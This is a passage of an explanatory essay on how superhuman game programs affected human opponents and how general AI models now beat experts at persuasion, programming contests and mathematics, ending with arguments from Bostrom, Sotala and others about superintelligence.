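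This fits the definition of intimidation given at the start, because Kasparov's belief about his opponent's strength changed what he did. Intimidation wasn't the only cause, since he had also been defending a miserable position for nearly four hours and wanted to get away from the board. His memory may not be exact, because he was writing 20 years later. He recalled storming out, but The Independent's *Kasparov beaten as Deep Blue draws level* says he left the room calmly.

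After the third game, a draw, Kasparov suggested that people might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves. He could not understand how the program that found the bishop move had missed an "easy" draw. It missed the draw because, unlike the bishop move, the draw was beyond the depth of its search. In the fourth game he missed at least one win and drew again. The match was level, but Schaeffer and Plaat thought he looked beaten.

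Kasparov drew the fifth game as well. In the sixth, he reversed the order of two moves in a well-known opening on move seven, and he resigned after 19 moves. Some people thought it was a deliberate trap. Schaeffer and Plaat think it was a slip, and cite the horror on his face.

How much of this was fear is disputed. A week after the match, Kasparov said the second game had left a scar and kept him from concentrating. But both of his losses came in openings he rarely played, which he had chosen as part of a plan, perhaps a bad one, for facing a computer. The resignation is the clearest case of fear, and it alone may have turned a drawn match into a loss. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, so the score would have been 3–3 if Kasparov had found the draw and every other result had stayed the same.

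Secrecy made the machine more frightening. Kasparov had seen none of the new Deep Blue's games before the match, and he later called keeping it hidden the strongest move anyone made. Within five years, commercial engines could reproduce all its best moves. By 2017, the engine on his laptop rated Deep Blue's famous bishop move about equal to the queen move he had expected, and he apologised to the machine's team.

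### How a reputation for calculation deters attacks

Kasparov trusted the machine's reputation instead of calculating for himself. The same habit can deter a Go player from attacking a group that a program has left undefended, because the player assumes the program already has an answer. Yangcheng Evening News observed this assumption during Shin Jin-seo's match.

This caution is partly rational. Suppose KataGo leaves a group undefended, and an attack would gain 15 points if the group is weak and lose 5 if it isn't. Attacking gains points on average only if the group has more than a 25% chance of being weak. If KataGo makes this mistake in only 5% of such positions, attacking every undefended group loses an average of 4 points per attack.

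But a strong player can also read the position. Suppose a professional recognises 90% of the groups that are really weak, and wrongly believes that an attack will work on 10% of the safe ones. The reading makes the chance that the group is weak

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

That is enough to make the attack worthwhile, with an average gain of about 1.4 points. Against a human opponent who leaves a weak group one time in five, the same reading would be right 69% of the time. A player should therefore trust their own reading less against KataGo, but not ignore it. A player who assumes the program makes no mistakes will reject this attack along with the bad ones, and will never learn which kinds of position the program misjudges.

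It isn't clear that this happened to Shin, who had a lead to protect, and the remark about deterrence was the newspaper's, not his. Shin said he had aimed to win all three games, but after losing the first heavily he thought that winning even one would be hard. He said the pressure grew in the middle of the second game, until he made himself calm down and found the right move. His timid play in the first game looks more like a loss of nerve than anything he did later did.

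To test for deterrence directly, researchers could use KataGo to find every sound attack that professionals passed up, then compare how often this happened against programs and against equally strong people. A higher rate against programs would be good evidence, provided that the positions were similar and the games had no handicap. Fan Hui fought more after his first loss, which would count against deterrence.

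### Experiments with robots

Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues measured discouragement in a contest for money (*Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, 2019). Sixty people each sat facing a robot arm and competed against it in ten two-minute rounds. Both counted the letter G in short strings of text and put a block in the bin for the right number, scoring a point for each correct answer. The robot worked at a different speed in each round, which gave it final scores from about 5 to 45. A screen showed the robot's projected score from the start, and every five seconds a voice read out the person's chance of winning.

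The prize was between $0.10 and $3.80, and the person's chance of winning it was

*p* = (person's score − robot's score + 50) / 100

Each extra point therefore raised the chance of winning by one percentage point, however fast the robot was. Someone who cared only about the expected money might have worked harder for a bigger prize, but the robot's speed would not have affected their effort.

The researchers expected a different result because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and judge both against what they expected. A person with little chance of winning therefore has less disappointment to fear. In the researchers' model, if losses count twice as much as gains, the value of an extra point is proportional to the person's chance of winning. For a $2 prize, a person who scores 20 has a 65% chance of winning against a robot that scores 5, and an extra point is worth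 2.6 cents. Against a robot that scores 45, the chance is 25% and an extra point is worth 1 cent.

People worked slightly less hard against a faster robot. Raising the robot's score from 5 to 45 lowered the human score by 1.72 points, or 8.4% (p = 0.002). The number of mistakes did not clearly change, so people slowed down rather than panicked. They also rated their own ability almost a point lower on a seven-point scale, even though the task never changed. Most of that drop remained after adjusting for people's own scores.

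The experiment had no human opponents for comparison, but in an earlier contest between people, each point scored by the first player lowered the second player's score by 0.045, close to the 0.043 in this experiment. The tasks differed and the earlier estimate is uncertain, but the comparison does not suggest that a robot discourages people more than a person does. One participant called the robot arm "just a prop" and said the real opponent was a counter going up.

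Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, repeated the experiment with 60 more people and changed the formula so that the robot's points raised the person's chance of winning. The discouragement disappeared, as each extra robot point went with a rise of 0.023 in the human score, which is too small to distinguish from zero but clearly different from the earlier fall. The prospect of losing therefore probably discouraged people, rather than the sight of a fast machine. A faster robot still lowered people's opinion of their own ability, though much less than before.

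Two other studies are indirectly relevant. *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2019) compared robots with people and found that participants performed worse alongside robots for the same pay. But they were sharing a task, not competing, and the study was about the lack of social pressure from a robot. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019), a humanoid robot called Pepper made encouraging or discouraging remarks while playing a game against people. Its remarks affected how they played, and over a quarter of them thought it was trying to distract them. An opponent's manner can therefore matter separately from its strength, although chess engines don't make such remarks.

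A direct test of whether machines intimidate people would have everyone play the same opponent, with half told that it was a program and half that it was a person. Any difference in play between the two groups would come only from what they believed about the opponent. The closest existing evidence is that Leela's odds bots do about as well against programs that imitate people as against people, which suggests that people lose few points to fear in those games.

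### What human superstars suggest

Economists have studied whether a dominant human makes rivals perform worse. None of this research involves machines, so it offers only a parallel.

Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, found that professional golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round when Tiger Woods was playing, and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. Golf is useful here because Woods could not interfere with anyone else's ball. Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse* adds that the effect was strongest among top-ranked players, and that Brown estimated it earned Woods about $6 million in extra prize money. The effect on scores is still small, since a four-round total is usually around 280 strokes.

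Later work casts doubt on Brown's finding. In *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars* (2014), Connolly and Rendleman argue that Brown's method was flawed and that the effect vanishes when they correct it. In *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (2017), Babington, Goerg and Kitchens got estimates close to Brown's for men's golf but could not rule out an effect of zero on highly ranked players. They found little sign of an effect in women's golf or alpine skiing. They also cite a study in which golfers paired with Woods did no worse than others, though they should have been affected most if Woods intimidated his opponents.

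*The Queen's Gambit* (Bilen and Matros, 2023) analyzes over 2 million chess moves from elite tournaments between 1962 and 2019. Against five dominant champions (Fischer, Karpov, Kasparov, Carlsen and Hou Yifan), players lost an average of 2.9 more centipawns a move than in their other games and were 18 percentage points more likely to lose. The extra error ranged from 1.9 centipawns a move against Carlsen to 4.5 against Hou.

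Stronger players win more often, which explains most of the extra losses without psychology. The extra errors are better evidence of a psychological effect, because Bilen and Matros compared positions of similar complexity. But they estimated complexity with a network trained on games by players rated about 2280 on average, and it may miss some of the problems that a world champion can set. Part of the 2.9 centipawns of extra error is therefore probably due to harder positions rather than fear.

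Games between two other players in the same tournament give a cleaner test, because the champion makes no moves in them. Across all the tournaments, the champion's presence made no clear difference. When either Kasparov or Karpov took part without the other, the top quarter of the other players erred by about 1.7 centipawns a move less than usual. When Hou Yifan took part, the top quarter of the other players erred by about 5 centipawns a move more. Bilen and Matros conclude that a narrow gap in skill inspires people and a wide one discourages them. The evidence for discouragement is thin, since it comes from four tournaments with Hou and six without her.

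A superhuman program is much further ahead of its opponents than Carlsen is of his, so the parallel suggests that its opponents would be discouraged. But Hou's rivals were also losing their chance of first prize. Programs mostly play exhibition matches and practice games, and nobody's tournament prize depends on finishing above Stockfish. If the prospect of losing something causes the discouragement, as the robot experiments suggest, the effect should be weaker in those games.

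### Players who learn from losing

Some people respond to an unbeatable program by studying it. Jason Les, who lost to Libratus, said he was learning from how it thought and expected to become a better player. Fan Hui planned to study his losses and perhaps change his game. Hirano thought even the best players could practise with Ace, although in her experience adults never used ordinary table tennis machines. Although she had just asked whether anyone could beat it, she put its level at about the top ten among women and 50th among men.

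The fullest account is a blog post, *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, by a strong amateur who plays as ArnieChipmunk. He and his clubmates laughed at the idea of losing to a program that played without a queen, then lost three games in a row. They felt as if they were playing against God, a comparison Kasparov also made about Deep Blue's second game. At rook odds, ArnieChipmunk began to resign positions he was still winning because they looked too difficult to be worth the effort.

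His attitude changed at knight odds, when he noticed that Leela kept following the same plan in one particular endgame. He could lose that endgame as often as he liked and improve by one move each time. He resigned most other games at once to reach it sooner, not out of despair. He finally won at about three in the morning, after almost a thousand games in which he scored barely 1%. His persistence worked, but he lost sleep and the project spoiled his ordinary chess.

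Unlike Kasparov, he could play as many free games as he wanted, against an opponent that repeated itself, and check his ideas with Stockfish between attempts. Kasparov had six games, with a prize fund of $1.1 million, against a program whose games he had never seen.

### Which advantages frighten people

Speed is the only advantage an experiment has isolated, since the robot arm could outperform people only by working faster. A faster arm discouraged people, but only by about 8% over the whole range of speeds. Players seldom describe speed itself as frightening. Even Hirano, whose opponent Ace reacted far faster than she did, complained more about being unable to read or upset it than about its speed.

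A machine's steadiness seems to make opponents lose hope rather than alarm them, as Fan Hui's comparison of AlphaGo to a wall suggests. Opponents may not notice small gains in accuracy during play. For example, a Go player who loses a point or two at a time in quiet positions has no particular moment to be afraid of.

Players reacted most strongly when a machine's good judgement or good guessing produced a move they couldn't account for, and cheating seemed a natural explanation. Kim felt that Libratus could see his cards, and Kasparov suspected that grandmasters were helping Deep Blue. Calculation affected Kasparov differently. He expected a computer to calculate well, so he wasn't surprised when it did and didn't check whether it had made a mistake.

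This ordering rests mainly on a few people's descriptions of their own defeats, but it fits the fact that fear hasn't grown with the machines' strength. Deep Blue left Kasparov dejected while their match was still level, and it finished with 58% of the points. Nakamura kept asking for another game even though Leela scored 88% against him after giving up a knight.

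## Where general-purpose models beat people, and by what means

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Libratus could each play only one game. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, now beat some of the best people at persuasion, programming and mathematics. These contests rarely isolate a single advantage as cleanly as a game can, but one persuasion experiment nearly does.

### How AI out-persuaded champion debaters

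*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten UK policy proposals, chatted with a persuader for up to ten turns, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers compared their changes in opinion with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

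The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. They included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers, who earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

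| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four below the AI's average.

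### Speed, information or better arguments

The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

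The AI's lead therefore came from speed, length or both. The researchers capped both at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing a version that could write 300 words but had to wait a minute and a half would separate them. Length may well matter more, since a person needs over a minute to read 300 words and gains little from receiving them instantly.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra length helped because it added information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. People who talked with the restricted AI also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell by nearly twice as much as those for enjoyment or feeling understood.

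But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and still persuaded people as well as the restricted AI did with 12. Either they chose better claims or the rest of what they wrote also helped persuade people. So there is little sign that the AI argued better than the debaters, only that it could fit far more argument into the same conversation.

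Greater accuracy doesn't explain the AI's lead either. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

The AI's lead was larger when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. The researchers didn't slow the AI down in this experiment, so it isn't clear that the amount of information explains the gap.

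Most of the effect on opinions wore off. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

The setting may also have hurt the human persuaders. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while the other person was writing. These rules kept out AI-generated answers but also slowed honest debaters. In face-to-face debate, nobody can deliver 300 words in a second, and a person's manner and standing may count for more.

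The median length of these policy conversations was 14 minutes, and campaigners seldom get that much of a voter's attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models also out-persuaded standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But Hackenburg and colleagues caution that in mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

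### Programming contests in 2025 and 2026

Programming contests come in two main kinds. In an algorithmic contest, a program must give the correct answer within a time limit, so each problem is either solved or not. A heuristic contest has one open-ended problem with no known perfect answer, and the best score wins. The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan have a division for each kind and invite about a dozen of the world's best programmers. The world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) are algorithmic, and each university team of three shares one computer.

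| Contest | Time limit | AI | Best human or team |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic, 2025 | 10 hours | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| ICPC, 2025 | 5 hours | OpenAI 12 of 12 problems, Google 10 | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder heuristic, 2026 | 2 days, with a break overnight | 1st | 2nd |
| AtCoder algorithm, 2026 | 7 hours | 8,300 of 8,300 points | 4,300 points |

In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5% in a ten-hour contest that the model had led for most of the time. He was "barely alive" at the end, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* The ICPC has no 2026 result yet because it has scheduled its "2026" finals for April 2027.

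The organisers of the 2026 heuristic final chose a problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Psyho's guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that the number was hard to predict. His guess is a rough version of the extra-time test of speed. If it is right, people could have reached the same quality of solution with more time, and much of the system's lead came from its speed.

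The result of the algorithm final is harder to attribute to speed. The final had two easier problems (A and B), a harder one (C), and two exceptionally hard ones (D and E). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, nobody but the AI solved C or E. The scoring on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* implies that the best human solved A, B and D.

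OpenAI's system also struggled. In tests on earlier contests it had usually solved every problem in under an hour, but here it made several failed attempts at D and E in the first two hours. It solved D after about three hours and E later still. Psyho observed that AI used to find a solution quickly or not at all, and that this was no longer true. The system kept working after its first ideas failed, as good human competitors do.

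网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) gives a closer comparison of speed on a single problem. On 21 November 2026, 519 people entered a two-hour contest on the site Codeforces. Only the winner solved the hardest version of a problem about a two-player game, which took 39 minutes. Five days later, the journalists gave the same problem to three models without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a correct program in 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution. It had guessed a rule and tried to test it with a short program, but the journalists had switched off its tools.

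On that problem, GPT was about three times as fast as the best human, a much smaller gap than the one between Ace and a table tennis player. By then the winner had also been working for 70 minutes and had already solved an easier version, while the models started fresh and had only this problem to solve.

### Many attempts and a way to check them

The main insight in the Codeforces problem was the simple rule that the player whose biggest piece is larger wins, and if the biggest pieces are equal, the player with more of them wins. A contestant who suspects such a rule can test it with a slow program that tries every possibility in small cases. GPT and Gemini could run code. Willison (2025) confirmed with an OpenAI researcher that the company's system at the ICPC could too.

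Producing many answers is worthwhile when they can be checked. More attempts raise the chance of at least one success, just as more moves in a chess game raise the chance of at least one error. If its attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. A person can't make 50 fresh attempts in an afternoon, but a company can run 50 copies of a model at once.

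Programming contests penalize wrong guesses only lightly. At AtCoder, a wrong answer adds five minutes to a time used only to break ties. At the ICPC, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an experimental OpenAI model needed nine submissions to solve the last one. OpenAI's 2026 system consisted of a model similar to GPT-5.6 and a small program that applied more computing power during the contest. Sakana AI reports that its agent beat 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest, using several companies' models to write code in parallel for about $1,300.

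*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) measured how much repeated attempts can add to a model's score. A small language model scored 130 points on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Training on 22,000 contest problems raised its score to 291. Letting it write many different solutions, evaluate them and refine the best raised the score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438. Retrying and checking therefore added slightly more than the training did, although they might have added much less to the untrained model. A larger version scored 535 out of 600 in the 2026 olympiad, under the same time and submission limits as the students. The best student scored 498. These models were trained specifically for contests, so they fall somewhere between narrow and general-purpose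 systems.

Extra copies of a model help less when they all make the same mistake. Searching deeper didn't protect KataGo from the ring attack because every line relied on the same faulty evaluation. Similarly, 50 copies of a model that misreads a problem will probably all misread it. Using models from different companies, as Sakana AI did, should reduce this risk.

### A proof found in three days

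Mathematics has an even better checker than programming does. Lean is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in its formal language. A model can try an argument, see where it fails and try again, without a mathematician reading every attempt.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used this approach to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It concerns formulas that take *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and give a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is roughly how much the result changes, on average, when that bit flips. The degree *d* is the largest number of bits that the formula multiplies together. The conjecture says that if the result varies by a reasonable amount over random inputs, some single bit has an influence of at least

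1 / poly(*d*)

where poly(*d*) is a fixed polynomial in *d*. The number of bits doesn't matter. The average of a thousand bits is not a counterexample. No single bit has much influence on it, but the average of random bits is nearly always close to one half, so the result hardly varies.

The conjecture matters for quantum computers because the chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a formula of this kind, with a degree at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads its input. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining bit until the result barely varies. It would then need at most polynomially more reads than the quantum computer to answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

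PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says PSI's research system, running copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the system analysed existing results, proposed approaches and checked intermediate steps. It had a complete proof on the third day, then improved the proof twice. Every version passed Lean's checks.

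Comparing three days with 17 years exaggerates the difference in speed, because nobody had worked on the conjecture full time for 17 years, and PSI's system could draw on everything people had published about it, including a proof of a special case by four researchers. Those researchers are now writing a shorter account of the new proof. The speed is still remarkable, and human attempts had also gone wrong, including one in 2019 that Aaronson had written about on his blog.

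Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that most experts already doubted that the speedups the conjecture rules out could exist. The system stood out by finding the proof they lacked, which meant combining known techniques and discarding many lines of argument that failed. A model that knows more techniques and can test more combinations has an obvious advantage at this, though PSI's result doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

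Human experts have since worked through and understood PSI's proof. Some AI proofs are much harder to follow. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. Her husband, Aaronson, reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that she called the proof's central construction "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help.

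Her reaction resembles what players said about moves they couldn't account for. Some of it concerns bad writing rather than strange ideas, since the paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied. She still suspected that a more natural proof existed, so the result hadn't ended her interest in the problem.

### What a time horizon measures

Contest problems take a person hours at most. The research organisation METR measures how models cope with longer work by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model takes. METR gives models a range of tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve that can be written as

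chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a form of the Elo formula, with task length in place of the opponent's rating.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and *β* is 1. It completes 80% of the tasks that take a person one hour, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes, so it still needs supervision on an afternoon's work.

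The horizon depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a four-hour task consists of 48 five-minute steps, and one uncorrected error at any step ruins the result. To succeed half the time, the model can leave an uncorrected error on only 1.4% of steps. To double its horizon, it must halve that rate by making fewer mistakes or correcting more of them. A longer horizon therefore partly reflects what the chess section called steadiness and partly the ability to recover from mistakes. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model plans further ahead.

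When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and automatic scoring, and much paid work has neither.

### How the pattern differs from games

In Go, judgement probably explains more of the programs' lead than calculation does. In programming and mathematics it is harder to tell how good a model's judgement is, because a model that can test its answers doesn't need to be right first time. A research report has no such test, and experts may disagree about which of its findings matter most, so a lead in contests may not carry over to research reports.

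These contests have hardly tested the ability to handle hidden information. Persuasion can involve this ability, because a good persuader works out what the other person believes and fears. In most conversations with a human persuader, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These persuaders did no better than those who relied on facts, and the AI led them by 6 points. This suggests that the AI didn't need to read people especially well to win, but it doesn't show that the AI read them badly.

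Breadth of knowledge and the ability to run many copies barely matter in board games. Everything a chess player needs to know is about chess, and extra copies of an engine only make the search larger. But in persuasion, one model could supply facts about all ten policies without the days of preparation the debaters had. In mathematics, a model can draw on results from combinations of fields that few people know.

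No experiment has yet separated the effect of breadth from that of speed. Hackenburg and colleagues' design could do so if debaters were allowed to paste in facts from a prepared file. They would still use their own knowledge and judgement but would lose most of their disadvantage in typing, so any lead the AI still had would have to come from knowing more or choosing better.

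## What narrow dominance implies about general intelligence

A program that beats everyone at Go is superhuman, but it isn't a superintelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve that term for a general system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task, which rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold. They suggest testing whether the system can beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and finish at least ten times sooner. Success at games is evidence about such a system only if the advantages behind it also work on other tasks.

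### Three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at tasks they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't.

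The speed of a system's components is a poor guide to the speed of the whole system. Bostrom points out that computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons, but Ace, which is built from such components, reacts only eleven times faster than a table tennis professional because its cameras and calculations take time.

Most game programs also don't think like a fast person. Chess gives a rough idea of what a fast person could do. In a 60-move game, the slow time limit used in Jerusalem allows about 24 times as much thinking time as the usual blitz limit. The Leela project puts the usual difference in playing strength at about 500 Elo points, so someone who thought 24 times faster than an equally skilled opponent might score about 95%.

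Games offer less evidence about groups of AI agents. OpenAI Five's teamwork is the closest case among games, but the parallel attempts in programming contests are a better example. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising. They leave open whether near-identical copies can achieve more than that together. Some tasks hardly benefit from extra workers. Ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only slightly sooner than one person would, while one person working ten times faster will find it in a tenth of the time.

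A commenter on the summary argues that science has the same problem. By his count, important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blames organisation, because scientists can't read or even notice most of their colleagues' work. Another commenter replies that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Copies of an AI that share everything they learn could ease an organisational bottleneck, but sharing wouldn't make the remaining problems any easier.

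Among narrow systems, the judgement of Go and chess programs is the closest evidence for what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. But the gap between these programs and people is unlike the one that keeps a dog from ever learning algebra, since grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas in a few sessions and Go professionals improved by studying programs. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture comes closer to Bostrom's description because an expert couldn't read it without an AI's help, though bad writing also made it hard to read.

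Bostrom also argues that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could design a better one. Narrow systems can't do this. Ace's quick reactions don't help it redesign its own arm, because it can't do engineering. The record of narrow systems therefore covers only what an advantage achieves directly, and may understate how much the same advantage would help a general system.

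### Sotala's list of advantages

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) groups the possible advantages of a mind that runs on a computer into four categories.

| Sotala's category | Closest narrow evidence | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: faster thought, more processing at once | Chess engines play better with more search | Doubling the search adds at most about 0.4 of a move |
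| Self-improvement: better algorithms, new mental modules, editable motives | Self-play makes programs stronger without human examples | People still design the program and its training |
| Co-operation: copies, shared aims, shared skills | Leela played up to 12 people at once in Jerusalem | Every copy has the same blind spots |
| Human handicaps: bias, computational limits | Programs play steadily and bluff at the right rate | Programs make systematic errors of their own |

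The evidence is strongest for human handicaps and weakest for self-improvement. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could avoid fatigue by saving a copy of itself while rested and restoring it later. Game programs don't tire, so they don't need to do this.

On self-improvement, Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. An AI that could find such algorithms itself could improve very quickly, but people found the ones behind this gain. Sotala adds that most of the advantages other than hardware and copying depend on minds being easy to modify, which they may not be.

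Genewein and colleagues' list overlaps with Sotala's but includes only advantages that grow with computing power, such as memory, processing speed and the ability to share experience between copies. AI's lead over humans in these areas should widen as computers improve. Steadiness isn't on their list, and it may explain a larger share of AI's wins now than in the future.

### Why faster thinking may not mean faster results

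Sotala uses a formula that Gene Amdahl devised to show how much a program gains from extra processors. The formula also applies to faster thinking. Suppose thinking takes up a share *f* of a task and becomes *n* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole task then becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If thinking takes half of a task's time, thinking 100 times faster makes the whole task only about twice as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98).

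| Share of the task that is thinking | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Ace seems to have run into this limit when its arm became the bottleneck and faster cameras saved almost no time. The AI that out-persuaded debaters still had to wait for people to read its messages. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living things or economies happen in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately, and building things also takes time. By Amdahl's formula, a system can meet their standard of working ten times faster than human experts only if the experts spend at least 90% of their time on work that it can speed up or avoid.

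The formula also assumes that the task stays the same. Sotala cites John Gustafson's reply that, in practice, the part of a problem that processors can share grows as the problem gets bigger, so extra processors let people solve larger problems. Similarly, a scientist who thought 100 times faster couldn't shorten a six-month experiment, but could do 50 years' worth of thinking while it ran. The next experiment might then be much better, and fewer might be needed.

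In a direct contest, even a small lead in speed can be valuable. Sotala notes that a mind 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of thinking every year.

### The argument from games

Games suggest a more ambitious conclusion than any single item on these lists. The argument has three premises:

1. People are far below the best possible play in games they have studied for centuries.
2. People are about as far below the best possible performance in most other activities that matter.
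3. The methods that took machines past people in games will work in those activities too.

If all three are true, a general system could be as far ahead of people at science or strategy as Stockfish is at chess.

The first premise is well supported for chess and Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any person. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes evidence that players born later make a larger share of optimal moves, and that this share has risen faster among those born after about 1980, who could learn from strong programs at home. People could not have improved like this if they had already reached the highest possible level of play.

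But the machines may already be close to perfect play. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) describes the skill of chess engines as "arguably measurably close to perfection". In Go, Nate Morse estimates that the best human is about three stones from perfect play and KataGo is within one. So the lead machines can have over people in games is large but limited.

### Is there as much room for improvement elsewhere?

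People may be unusually bad at games like chess. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* uses multiplication to explain why. Multiplication isn't inherently hard, but evolution didn't prepare people for it, so they use a vast brain very inefficiently to handle single digits. Early computers did best at tasks with rigid rules and simple operations, which suit the brain badly. If chess is partly such a task, a machine's lead at chess would exaggerate its likely lead in vision, movement or understanding other people, which evolution did prepare people for. Ace's wins are evidence against this, since returning a ball uses the abilities that evolution shaped, but Ace doesn't yet dominate the best men.

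Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give two reasons why even a superintelligence might not do much better than people at a task: people may already do it almost perfectly, or it may be too hard for either to do well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives noughts and crosses as an example of the easy kind and pinball of the hard kind, with chess in between. The argument from games holds only if most important activities are like chess.

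Narayanan argues in *AI as Normal Technology* that "most tasks aren't like chess". He thinks a lack of computing ability holds people back in chess, a lack of knowledge holds them back in medical research, and other limits hold them back in writing. More computing power would remove only the first of these limits.

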